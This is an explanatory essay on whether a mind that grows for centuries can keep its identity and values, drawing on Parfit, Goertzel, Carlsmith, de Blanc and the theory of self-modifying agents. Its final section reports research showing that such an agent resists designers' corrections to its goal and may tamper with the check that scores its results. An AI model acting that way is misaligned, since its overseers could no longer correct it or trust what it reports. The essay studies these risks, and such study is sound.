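Moravec's patient can refuse to continue as soon as pressing the button makes a difference. Bostrom's future self similarly advises anyone drawn to a better life to turn back at the first sign of harm. Both assume that harm can be noticed early and that the person who notices it will still object to it.

In Egan's novel, the first assumption fails. A physicist named Cass wants to create a tiny region of a new kind of vacuum, which she expects to last six trillionths of a second. Her colleagues persuade her to work up to it through experiments that introduce its features one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes. The earlier experiments all succeed, but the final one produces a vacuum that expands and consumes the space around it. One colleague suggests that the trials could not have revealed the danger, because none of them contained the full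 set of features. The physics is invented, but a mind could have the same problem. Ten enhancements might be harmless in every combination Marta had tried but disastrous when all ten were combined.

The second assumption fails if the changes affect the person who judges them. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to murder. One pill seems harmless, and the money could save lives. Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent of his original pacifism. But after five pills he cares slightly less about pacifism and sees no great harm in falling to 90 per cent. If each version of him accepts another five-point drop, after twenty rounds he will have a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to murder.

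The same problem can arise without money. Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg's co-author on backup copies, doubts that he should trust the values he would reach by repeatedly improving himself. He imagines a series of Armstrongs. The first wants to value other people more. The second makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and begins to care more about animals. The third asks why he should value humans above animals. Each Armstrong wants the next change for what seem to him good moral reasons, but the first did not agree to the values the series is moving towards.

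Alexander's remedy is a fence, a limit that a person commits to in advance and treats as special even though it could have been set elsewhere. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he took a sixth. Parfit's young Russian uses his wife's promise in much the same way. The fence has to be set early because after five pills, at 95 per cent, Gandhi would prefer to set it at 90.

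A limit excludes whatever good lies beyond it. It also needs an enforcer, which is a serious difficulty in an endless life. If Marta's friend enforces the limit and doesn't grow, then in ten centuries Marta will be a thousand times more capable than her friend and may persuade her to let the limit be crossed. If the friend grows too, she may stop seeing the point of the limit at about the same time as Marta does.

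### Goertzel's chain of close versions

Ben Goertzel, an artificial intelligence researcher, looked for a definition that would allow a mind to grow enormously without losing touch with itself. He proposed one in 2012, in *When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?*

He begins by treating a mind as a graph of state transitions. Each point is a state the mind can be in, and each arrow leads to a state that can follow it. Part of Marta's graph might start with a customer asking whether a violin is worth repairing. An arrow leads from there to the thought that the honest answer will disappoint him, and another leads from that thought to her telling him anyway.

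Two minds are close versions of each other if one graph maps approximately onto the other in a way that preserves its sequences. Suppose that after a year of growth, Marta notices the customer's tone of voice, estimates what the repair would cost in six cities and considers a dozen ways to phrase her reply. She now has hundreds of states where she used to have one. But if the states that correspond to the question still lead to those that correspond to the disappointing thought, and from there to the truth, the old sequence is intact inside the new mind. The definition suits growing minds because it allows the larger mind any number of further states that correspond to nothing in the smaller one.

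Marta at three thousand may be too different from Marta at thirty for any such map to work. Goertzel counts the two as distant versions if a chain of close versions joins them and every mind in the chain really existed. Without that last requirement, Marta would be a version of everyone, because a chain of possible people joins any two people. Parfit described such a chain, in which each person has a few more of the second person's memories and a few fewer of the first's than the one before.

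The chain doesn't guarantee that its ends resemble each other, because by the product formula even a small loss at every link can eventually leave them with almost nothing in common. So far, Goertzel's idea is similar to Parfit's continuity, but it defines more precisely what makes two neighbouring stages close.

He adds the condition that each stage of the growing mind must be able to model its near past and near future, so that it roughly understands what it has just been and what it is about to become. His example of growth that breaks this condition is becoming 1,000 times more intelligent overnight. In the evening, the person can't model the mind that will wake up, and no intermediate stages exist to explain one to the other.

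At Marta's rate, a thousandfold increase takes ten centuries, but at one per cent a day it takes less than two years. Whether two years is slow enough depends on how far ahead she can model her own growth, and the condition alone doesn't settle that. If she can model a mind up to a tenth more capable than her own, she needs at least 73 steps. After each step she has to wait until she understands her new self well enough to model the next, which limits how fast she can grow.

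The modelling must also be rough, because a mind that could work out every thought of its more capable successor would already have the successor's abilities. But a child who can't read can still understand that she will soon be able to, and guess that she will want books. Marta might likewise predict which of her projects she will still care about next year without knowing how she will carry them out.

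Goertzel admits that later stages may find the whole idea childish. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) had already written that an advanced enough successor might think his philosophy as silly as every other human one, and might not see itself as the same self. He did not expect to mourn the philosophy. This leaves a gap for someone in Marta's position, because the condition protects her only as long as each stage keeps it. At thirty she can foresee her near future, but not whether she will decide to make a sudden jump in her twentieth century of growth.

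### Staying true along a curved path

Goertzel's condition is that Marta can understand each step. The title of Egan's novel refers to a stricter idea, that each step should also be faithful to the person who takes it. In the novel, a nine-year-old boy who can expect to outlive the stars is afraid of becoming someone else. His father explains a geometric construction for carrying an arrow along a path without turning it.

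The arrow's tail is at a point A on the path, and its tip is at X. B is the next point on the path. A line runs from A to the midpoint of the line XB, then continues for the same distance to a point Y. The new arrow runs from B to Y. On a flat sheet of paper, the four points form a parallelogram, so the new arrow is parallel to the old one. Repeating the construction builds a ladder along the path. On a curved surface, if the rungs are close together, each arrow is as nearly parallel to the last as is possible on that surface.

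When an arrow is carried across a curved surface, its final direction depends on the route. Suppose two arrows start at the same point on the equator, both pointing north. One is carried straight to the North Pole, and the other is carried a quarter of the way around the equator and then north to the pole. Nobody turns either arrow along the way, but at the pole they are at right angles to each other. The angle between them depends on the area between the two routes, so it is small when the routes stay close together.

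The boy's father says that people never stop changing but "that doesn't mean you have to drift in the wind". Each day you can make your own honest choice about who to become, based on who you have been and what you have newly seen. Someone who started in the same place and made equally honest choices along another route may end up with different values. If one copy of Marta loses her brother before she studies philosophy and another loses him after, each might respond honestly to everything that happens to her, and they might still disagree forever about what they owe the dead.

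On a curved surface, whether two arrows at distant points have the same direction depends on the path used to compare them. If this picture is right, whether Marta at three thousand has the same values she had at thirty may likewise depend on the route she took between those ages. Some things stay constant along any path, since an arrow keeps its length and two arrows carried together keep the same angle between them. By analogy, Marta's values might all shift together while the relations between them stayed the same.

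The analogy is limited because geometry has an exact rule for what counts as not turning, and nobody has such a rule for minds. Without one, "staying true to yourself" depends on Marta's sense that a choice is honest, and Gandhi might have had that sense before taking each pill.

Egan's Cass lives in a world where people can turn themselves into anything, and she thinks that "the only way to maintain an identity was to draw your own boundaries". She insists on having a physical body and refuses comforting illusions, but she also believes she must keep asking whether her boundaries are in the right place. After keeping strictly to them for five years, she deliberately breaks one, because going home unchanged now seems to her like a kind of death.

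### The options compared

Between staying exactly as she is and becoming something wholly different, Marta has several choices. Each keeps something different constant.

| Option | What it keeps constant | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capacity with forgetting | Size, speed and human scale | New memories displace old ones | The contents turn over completely, and an endless life repeats |
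| Slow expansion of the substrate | An unbroken chain, and possibly every early memory | Space, energy and longer signal delays | Early parts become diluted, and the mind slows down or divides |
| New abilities around a protected centre | Chosen traits and memories | The centre holds up everything that depends on it | The rest of the mind bypasses the centre or gradually replaces it |
| Growth each stage can understand | Continuity and knowledge of nearby selves | Growth no faster than self-knowledge | The ends may share nothing, and a later stage may drop the condition |
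| Growth each stage must approve | Consent at every step | Improvements that the present self dislikes | Each approval can change the one who gives the next |
| Reversible growth with backups | An earlier state that can be restored | Storage, and the loss of everything since the backup | The grown mind refuses to go back, or the backup becomes unusable |
| An unchanged copy beside a growing one | The original character, in the copy | Two people with a claim to one life | The copy changes by living, or has no life |
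| Total transformation | At most a causal line of descent | Everything by which she would now judge the result | She may be unable to tell it from death followed by replacement |

A mind can stop growing and still change completely, so fixed capacity is less conservative than it looks. Lewis's Methuselah never grew, yet he kept hardly anything for more than 137 years. If Marta wants to keep particular memories in a store of fixed size, she has to reserve space for them permanently, which leaves less room for new ones.

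A protected centre is the most promising option because everything outside it can grow freely. Suppose Marta leaves her original mind untouched, gives it the final say and builds faster faculties around it. If those faculties think a thousand times faster than the centre, each second it spends on a decision will seem to them like seventeen minutes, and a night's sleep like eleven months. She will face constant pressure to let the faster parts decide small matters on their own, then larger ones.

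The centre could also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Moravec imagines a computer connected to the cable of nerve fibres between the two halves of a brain. At first it only monitors the traffic. Later it learns to think as the halves do and adds its own messages. As the brain ages and fails, the computer takes over the lost functions until it contains the whole mind. Moravec finds a similar case in Vinge's novel *True Names*, where an old woman with advancing senility writes routines to replace her abilities as she loses them, and hopes to finish before she dies. In both cases, additions that begin by helping the original mind end up replacing it. Moravec considers this a success, although it would be a failure for anyone who wanted to protect the centre.

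Backups make growth reversible, though perhaps only for a short time. Moravec notes that restoring an old tape brings back the person as she was when it was made and loses everything since. He thinks that destroying one of two copies at the instant of copying kills no one, but that destroying it after a year of separate life is murder. Similarly, Cass regards losing a few minutes as amnesia, but is no longer sure when she faces losing five years. The Cass stored on Earth would wake unchanged and learn that the bolder person she had hoped to become was dead.

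So if Marta wants the option of going back, she has to decide who may use it. If the grown Marta must agree, she can refuse, and after a few centuries she probably will. If Marta at thirty leaves instructions to restore her younger self whenever certain conditions hold, she gives herself the power to end someone who has lived longer than she has.

Keeping an unchanged copy avoids that conflict, since neither has to end for the other to exist. But it creates a dispute about who inherits the life they shared. Chalmers finds it natural that the biological Dave would keep the house and the friends if scanners copied him without harming him. In Marta's case, the one who stays the same and the one who grows could both have a good claim to her relationship with her brother. Moravec suggests that two versions of a person could later merge their memories, each labelled with the body it came from.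 That would keep the two in touch, but the unchanged copy would change as she took in experiences from a far larger mind.

A copy that runs will change anyway, as she makes new friends and forgets old ones. If she stays at a fixed size for ever, she will eventually repeat herself. Only a copy that never runs stays exactly as it is, and it preserves the woman of thirty only as a stored record.

Marta can combine several options. She could store a copy of herself at thirty, grow only as fast as she can understand, and give a friend the power to halt her at an agreed point. The copy would remain if the friend failed to halt her, and she would still have understood each step if the copy decayed. The drawbacks also add up, since she would grow slowly, pay for storage and give up whatever lay beyond the agreed point.

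Total transformation has the fewest restrictions and gives Marta the least reason to expect that she will recognise the result. On Moravec's forecast, her memories would survive because other minds would have taken them up. One of those minds might remember her falling off the harbour wall, along with ten million other childhoods, and have no more reason to call itself Marta than to use any of the other names.

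## Whether a core of values can persist

Total transformation would leave Marta with nothing by which to judge the result. She could still judge it if she kept her core values, which organise her other desires and which she uses to judge changes to herself. Max More thinks these values can survive even a drastic change. He argues this in reply to Raymond Martin, who imagines an operation that makes you the person you most want to be in exchange for your memories.

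### Becoming your ideal self

Martin expects most people to accept. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* quotes his conclusion that many of us "crave to be fulfilled more than we crave to be". Martin (1997) argues in *Transformation* that people dislike the idea of becoming food for worms mainly because they don't identify with the worms, not because they would lose their identity. He thinks that if people identified fully with what they would become, many would give up their identity for a large enough benefit.

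More replied that most people who accepted the operation would keep their values, and with them their identity. People choose their ideal self by their ideals, so if Marta values honesty, she won't picture her ideal self as a liar. Values also shape a person's plans, skills and habits, so a self that keeps Marta's values keeps enough of her that she would become that self rather than be replaced by it. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), More argues that memories count for little by comparison. If he acquired Churchill's memories of the war but stayed timid and bored by politics, he says, he would still not be Churchill. Experiments give him some support, since people judging identity tend to treat moral traits as central to the self.

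More's reply depends on his claim, nearly true by definition, that an ideal self must share your values. He takes his account of values from the philosopher Stephen White, who imagines a pill that lets you add, remove or adjust any desire that is not merely a means to something else. Only your other desires could give you a reason to use the pill. A drinker might remove his craving for alcohol, though it is his strongest desire, because it conflicts with his wishes for health, work and friendship. His values are the desires that he would keep and that many of his other desires support. White adds unconditional commitments, such as an actor's wish to keep his artistic integrity even if he later stops caring about it. White calls these the "conative core", and other desires have to adjust to them.

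More accepts that the reply fails for someone with weak values. He describes a person who follows one motive today and a wildly different one tomorrow, and thinks most children are close to this. If such a person chose an ideal self, it would reflect whatever she wanted that day, and the operation might well replace her with someone else.

Conflicting values are a harder case. Suppose Marta wants to be honest, plain-spoken, kind and popular. The first two desires support each other, as do the last two, but the two pairs conflict. With White's pill, she could remove either pair and have a coherent character. Each of these ideal selves shares half her values, so More's argument gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. If two copies of Marta chose differently, they would have none of these four values in common.

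Marta may also be mistaken about a value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she knew that her passion came from wanting to impress a friend. More could answer that the cause was never one of Betty's values. But then Marta can't be sure that honesty is one of hers until she has learned everything that might change her mind about it.

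More himself uses honesty as an example against White. A commitment never to lie to your friends may seem unconditional when you make it. You might later see that it conflicts with many of your other desires, including the desire not to hurt those friends, and decide to modify it. More concludes that a rational person has no unshakable commitments.

Over an endless series of operations, this allows the kind of drift that worried Armstrong. Marta might add kindness to her honesty, then relax her honesty where the two conflict, and later let go of what is left of it because so few of her desires still support it. Each time, she would choose an ideal that her current values supported as a whole. So even if More's argument is correct about every step, Marta could end up without the values she started with.

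### How growth puts pressure on values

In the example of Gandhi's pills, each pill acts directly on his values. Growth can also change values indirectly, because new abilities can separate two aims that used to coincide. At thirty, Marta refuses to say anything false and also refuses to deceive anyone. She can seldom predict what people will conclude from her words, so she has almost no chance to do one without the other. A much greater Marta could find, among a thousand true sentences, the one that would convince a customer that his valuable violin was worthless. She would then have to decide which of her two refusals mattered.

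New abilities also bring new desires. As More notes, people tend to want to do what they are good at, and practice and praise can turn an ability into a trait around which they organise much of their lives. If Marta became extremely persuasive, she would probably start to enjoy persuading people, and she would weigh this desire the next time she reviewed her values. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of desires, since 20 desires form 190 pairs and 200 form 19,900.

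The most basic pressure on a core of values comes from learning. People state their values in terms of how they understand the world, and a mind may replace that understanding as it grows.

### When a value refers to something that isn't there

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) analyses this problem. De Blanc calls an agent's model of its surroundings its ontology, and assumes that the agent's goal is a utility function, which gives each state in the model a number for how desirable it is. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. Its goal would then be undefined, and it couldn't plan until it found a way to restate the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

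His solution is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one. Both models have a finite number of states and give probabilities for what follows each action and for what the agent observes in each state. The translation, φ, matches every new state with one or more old states and gives a probability for each match. A second translation translates old states into new ones.

To test the translations between the old and new models, de Blanc takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly. The same test should work in the other direction, and the two models should also agree on what the agent will observe. A computer searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total error. The new utility function then uses φ to translate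 a new state into old states and averages the values that the old utility function U gives them, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives his best translation and the values that result from his goal. It also gives the values that result from a second goal, added here for comparison, of standing in the third of the four cells.

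| New cell | Old cell it matches | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the first goal, the agent still aims for the right end, as most people would expect. The second goal is ambiguous, because the third of four cells is both third from the left and next to the right end. In a corridor of five cells these are different places, and the translation favours the one next to the end, though nothing in the original goal implied that choice.

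Honesty could be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose Marta's old model of a conversation has two outcomes: telling the truth, with a value of 1, and lying, with a value of 0. Her new model adds a third, saying something true in order to mislead. This resembles telling the truth in its words and lying in its effect. If the best translation matches it equally with each, its value is one half, but if effects count for more, its value could be close to zero. The statistical fit between the two models would then determine her answer to a moral question she had never considered.

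De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, which would not be true of a growing mind. An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own perceptions, which remain part of every model it has. De Blanc rejects this because perceptions only stand in for the things we care about, and an agent might learn to manipulate them. If Marta's goal were never to feel that she had lied, she could achieve it by dulling the feeling.

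Some concepts do carry over reliably. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two minds that make the same predictions about a set of observations but may explain them with different concepts. They prove that a concept in one mind can always be translated into the other's concepts if it meets two conditions. Each part of the observations must be enough on its own to determine the concept, and once the concept is known, the parts must give no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. It can be determined from any large enough portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about those of another. So a mind that had stopped thinking in terms of atoms could still work out what "temperature" had meant. The proof guarantees translation only for concepts that meet both conditions,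 and some sets of observations have no such concept.

If any decade of Marta's conversations showed whether she was honest, and knowing this left nothing more to learn about one decade from another, a greater mind that predicted those conversations equally well could recover the concept of honesty. Marta's honesty might come close to meeting these conditions, but it doesn't fully meet them because her decades have much else in common, such as her sense of humour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the result as a first answer to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. The result does not show that the greater mind would care about honesty, since a mind can understand a value without holding it, as a historian can with chivalry.

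### Choosing values you cannot yet judge

More assumes that Marta can describe her ideal self before she becomes it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences make this impossible. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes what you care about most. Having a child can do both. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019) begins with an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. Every vampire you ask recommends it, including a friend who used to find blood disgusting. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and the bite may have changed what these vampires want. Similarly, if an enlargement makes everyone who has it glad of it, their gladness is poor evidence that Marta should want it now.

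Some philosophers reply that you can choose rationally without knowing what an experience will be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems reasonable to take a look. But Marta's enlargement, unlike a look into the box, might change the standards by which she would judge whether it was a success.

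Growing slowly doesn't remove the difficulty either. According to the same entry, love can transform people gradually. Neither the first coffee with a new acquaintance nor the first dinner is transformative, but after several decades the couple may have become people they could not have imagined. Marta could understand every step of her growth just before she took it, as Goertzel requires, and still be unable to foresee where the steps would lead.

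Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, asks whose values should count in such a choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 essay on the blog Open for Debate, he proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them, much as a government decides for its citizens. The present self must give some weight to future selves because the decision affects them, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

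Suppose Marta rates her present life at 8 out of 10 and an enlarged life, in which she would care less about honesty, at 3. She expects her enlarged self to rate that life at 9. If the two selves have equal weight, the enlarged life scores 6 and she should refuse it. If her present self has only a tenth of the weight, it scores 8.4 and she should accept. The two lives tie at 8 when her present self has a sixth of the weight. Pettigrew says the duties between selves do not determine exact weights, so both choices may be rational.

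An endless life makes the weights harder to set. If every century's self counts equally, the weight of Marta at thirty shrinks towards zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on selves whose values it will create. She might then do best by becoming someone delighted with everything. Paul objects that the proposal treats future selves like other people. The proposal also assumes that a 9 means the same for one self as for another, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every way of giving weight to future preferences needs some such comparison.

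Marta's honesty could also last in a different way, through what Pettigrew describes as a debt to past selves. If she lost customers at thirty because she was honest, and her later selves benefit from the reputation she earned, they may owe it to her younger self to give her values some weight even after they stop sharing them.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who deliberately work towards a value they don't yet grasp. A student may take a class in order to learn to love classical music. She wants more than a grade, though she can't yet hear most of what makes the music worth loving. She acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one she knows is incomplete and expects to understand better later. Acting on such a reason isn't a blind leap, as becoming a vampire would be, and it doesn't require the student to have the value in full already, as More's account seems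 to.

As a child, Marta may have told the truth because her brother got angry when she lied. By thirty, she might see that people can rely on each other only if they are truthful, and at three thousand she might understand still more. Her reasons would have changed completely, but we could plausibly describe her honesty as one value that she understood better and better.

But a Marta who had become a skilled manipulator could tell a similar story, describing her old honesty as a beginner's attempt to give people whatever beliefs were best for them. Her satisfaction can't show which story is true. A better test is whether she could explain what her younger self had been missing, in terms that self would accept. This test stops working once she has grown too much to give such an explanation.

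### Three candidates for a core

Marta could keep the content of her values fixed, or the method she uses to revise them, or just a few commitments and let everything else change.

To keep the content of a value fixed, she might adopt the rule "never say what I believe to be false" and never change its wording. Other people could check whether she was following it. But the rule would still let her mislead people with true statements, and it would be unclear how to apply it to cases she had not imagined, such as whether she lies when she hides a fact from a copy of herself or edits her own memory. She could keep her old concepts just for interpreting the rule, but they would not cover the new cases either.

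Marta would also have to separate her values from the rest of her mind. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose only goal, to make paperclips, is stored in its own slot in its program. Engineers could increase the robot's intelligence without changing the slot. He assumes that people have no such slot and that their values, beliefs and habits are tangled together. Even if rational agents have reason to protect their goals from change, as some theorists argue, Marta would first need to work out what her goals were.

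A fixed procedure for changing her values lets her correct mistakes. For example, she might change a value only if she had all the relevant facts and still wanted the change after a year's thought. If her honesty rested on a false belief, she could find that out and revise it. But she could follow the procedure perfectly and still end up a liar. The procedure also isn't neutral. If she insists on deciding calmly, she assumes that anger at an injustice distorts her judgment, and someone else might think that anger reveals what calm people miss. A greater mind might also replace the concepts of "thought" and "wanting", so a procedure can undergo an ontological crisis too.

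The third candidate is close to White's conative core. Marta might commit to never deceiving anyone who trusts her and never letting anyone alter her desires without her understanding, and leave everything else open. A short list has fewer internal conflicts and needs less translation than a full set of values. A prohibition is also easier to keep forever than a goal because it allows so many ways of living, but for the same reason it preserves less. For example, a mind that never spoke to anyone would never lie to them, but it would have hardly anything in common with a violin repairer who tells her customers the truth.

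A few commitments seem the best of the three options, provided Marta records their purpose as well as their wording. If she writes down that she refuses to lie because people rely on what she tells them, a later self has a reason to treat a true but misleading statement as a violation. That self would still have to interpret "rely". More would add that she should be able to revise even these commitments, which would make them very durable but not fixed.

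### Keeping values or learning better ones

If Marta makes her commitment to honesty permanent at thirty, she can't correct whatever she has misunderstood about it, but if she leaves it open to revision, she may lose it through what looks like learning. One possible solution is to let an ideal version of herself decide, someone who began as Marta, knew everything relevant and had reflected on it thoroughly. If that version still valued honesty, Marta should keep it, and if not, she would lose nothing by giving it up.

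Carlsmith argues that there may be no single ideal version of a person. What someone comes to value can depend on the order in which she reads books, meets people and has other experiences, even if she eventually has all the same ones. One fully informed Marta might become more truthful, while another, who learned the same things in a different order, might decide that truthfulness was a crude habit. He also imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who finds out that it would convert her too has to decide whether reading it counts as learning or brainwashing, even though she would call it learning afterwards.

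Marta's present attitudes may conflict about which process of reflection is right, and if they settle the question, she can never discover that she chose the wrong process. Consulting her ideal self instead would be circular, because which self counts as ideal depends on the process. Nor is a process right just because it produces someone who approves of it, since successful brainwashing does that too. Adding more reflection doesn't settle the question either. If ten copies of her think for a thousand years, she can still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a million years.

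She might also be unable to assess a very advanced version. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light. This being can't explain the patterns' appeal and says they are probably not conscious, but it insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it sees something precious that he is missing or has become alien to him.

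He does allow that the many possible versions might agree on some things. Hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can treat those as mistakes even if the versions disagree about everything else. This suggests that Marta should fix only the commitments that nearly all her plausible ideal versions would share. She might then rule out cruelty but leave honesty open, if many of the versions would lie to spare someone pain.

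When our possible selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks we have to choose, and that the choice partly creates our values. He can treat each possible self as an adviser and decide how far to trust it, but none has authority over him unless he grants it. So Marta could decide at thirty that a later self who deceives people who trust her has not kept her values, whatever that self has learned since. She would be entitled to judge her later selves by that standard, but they might not accept it, and they would decide what to change next.

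## Proofs about agents that rewrite themselves

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would not drift as Marta might. It would judge every change by the goals it already had, so it would nearly always judge changing those goals to be a bad idea. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) concludes that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification.

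Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. An arsonist suggests a change that would make it want to burn them. The agent predicts that accepting would lead to fewer books, and it still loves books while it is deciding, so it refuses. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he says that "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". If every version of the agent reasons this way, the goal stays constant from one version to the next, however much the agent's memory, speed and program change.

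Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to itself, as when the agent wants its own stored goal to have a certain value. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. And an agent with enemies might give itself a real desire for revenge, and show it to them, to deter attacks on the things it already cares about. He thinks the first two are unlikely. The third could matter to a mind that lives forever among rivals, because it might keep acquiring new desires to protect what it already values.

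### Which agents keep their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into theorems. At each step, the agent acts in the world and picks the program or goal that will guide its next action. Its goal gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying a score t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is below 1, so later scores count for less.

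Whether the goal survives depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose an agent's goal is to win at chess, and it finds a bug that would let it replace this goal with one that gives every outcome the highest score. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. It replaces its goal, because it will then be fully satisfied whatever happens on the board. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal but predicts its later moves as if its program could not change. It sees no difference between replacing the goal and keeping it, so it may do either. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but it predicts what the altered program would do. It sees that a player satisfied with any outcome would lose, so it keeps its goal.

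Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal program, every program it later adopts will act equally well by the original goal. The proof is by induction. An optimal program never chooses a successor that would act worse in some situation that might arise, because that choice would lower the expected score. The successor it chooses is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will keep its goal if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem also covers agents that sometimes make changes for no gain.

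If Marta reasons hedonistically, she asks only whether she'll be glad afterwards, and the vampires' enthusiasm should persuade her. If she reasons realistically, she asks what the vampire would do and whether she approves of it now.

The agent in the theorem keeps its original goal exactly, including any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its goal. If the designers meant the goal to improve as the agent learned, the agent will have a reason to stop that learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the agent will tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

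The theorem is also of limited use for understanding minds that grow. Its agent already makes the best possible choice from a fixed list of actions in every situation, so it has nothing to gain from becoming more intelligent. The theorem covers an endless series of rewrites, but none of them makes the agent better at reaching its goal.

### How small mistakes can grow

An agent that could still improve must sometimes choose badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider one whose choices fall short of the best by at most a small amount ε, measured in expected future score. If it can't rewrite itself, it never loses more than ε from any point onwards. If it can, the loss from step t onwards can be as large as

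min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The second term is the highest total score the agent could get, so in the worst case it eventually loses everything.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so an agent that ignores small immediate losses will also ignore much larger distant ones. Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.95 and ε is 0.01. The highest possible total is 20. The loss can reach 0.13 after fifty years, 1.7 after a century and the full 20 after about 150 years. If Marta discounted her future at this rate, she might accept an enlargement that kept her honest for 150 years and then made her dishonest.

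Slightly wrong goals and beliefs are less dangerous. If an agent always chooses perfectly but its goal is slightly wrong, with an error of up to ε in the score for each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1−γ). With the same numbers, that is 0.4 out of 20, however much time passes. Tětek and colleagues find a similar fixed limit for slightly wrong beliefs about the world. Each version of the agent preserves what the previous one believed, so its errors persist but don't grow.

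These are worst cases. They show that near-perfect choice doesn't guarantee a stable goal, but many imperfect agents might do much better.

### A machine that demands proof

An agent can avoid bad changes to itself by making only those it has proved to be improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the early 2000s, works this way. As Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) explain in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, it runs its current program while searching for proofs, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, software, surroundings and goal. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so now has higher expected utility than not doing so. The second option includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that the machine has no reason to wait for a better rewrite.

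A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. It was unclear whether the rule Marta considered for accepting changes applied to itself. The Gödel machine's rule does, so the machine may stop requiring proofs if it first proves that stopping is best. It may also replace its goal, but only if it proves that the replacement is useful according to its current goal.

The drawback of this caution is that the machine never makes a change that it can't prove is an improvement. It might also need an extremely long time to find a proof. Schmidhuber showed that its search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the best proof method would need, but the constant can be enormous. Proving an improvement is especially hard when the successor also relies on proofs.

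### Löb's theorem

Suppose Marta turns herself into a machine of this sort. She says something to a customer only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that it's honest. She has designed a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. Before switching to it, she wants a proof that everything it says will be honest.

She can't check the successor's future statements one by one, because she would have to do all its thinking first. So she tries a general argument. The successor will make a statement only if T proves that the statement is honest, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the successor says will be honest. But she has to prove from T itself that whatever T proves is true, and in general she can't.

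The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". If T is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs, then

if T proves (□P → P), T also proves P.

In words, T can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway.

The proof uses a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P, which means "if T proves S, then P". If T proves S, it also proves □S → P. The proof of S can be checked within T, so T proves □S and therefore P. This reasoning can itself be carried out in T, so T proves □S → □P. Assume that T also proves □P → P. Combining this with □S → □P gives □S → P, which is equivalent to S, so T proves S. It therefore proves □S, and P follows.

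To approve her successor by the general argument, Marta would need T to prove "if T proves that this statement is honest, then it is honest" for every statement the successor might make. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every one of those statements is honest, including the lies. So if her axioms are reliable, she can't use this argument. It works only for statements that T can prove honest without it, and she wanted a successor so that she wouldn't have to find those proofs herself.

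Marta would have the same problem if she changed nothing. Tomorrow she will rely on proofs she hasn't found yet, and today she can't prove in general that their conclusions will be true. Her axioms may still be reliable, and someone with stronger axioms might be able to prove that they are sound. She can also still justify some rewrites. For example, if she finds a quicker way to multiply that gives the same answers, she can prove directly that the answers are the same.

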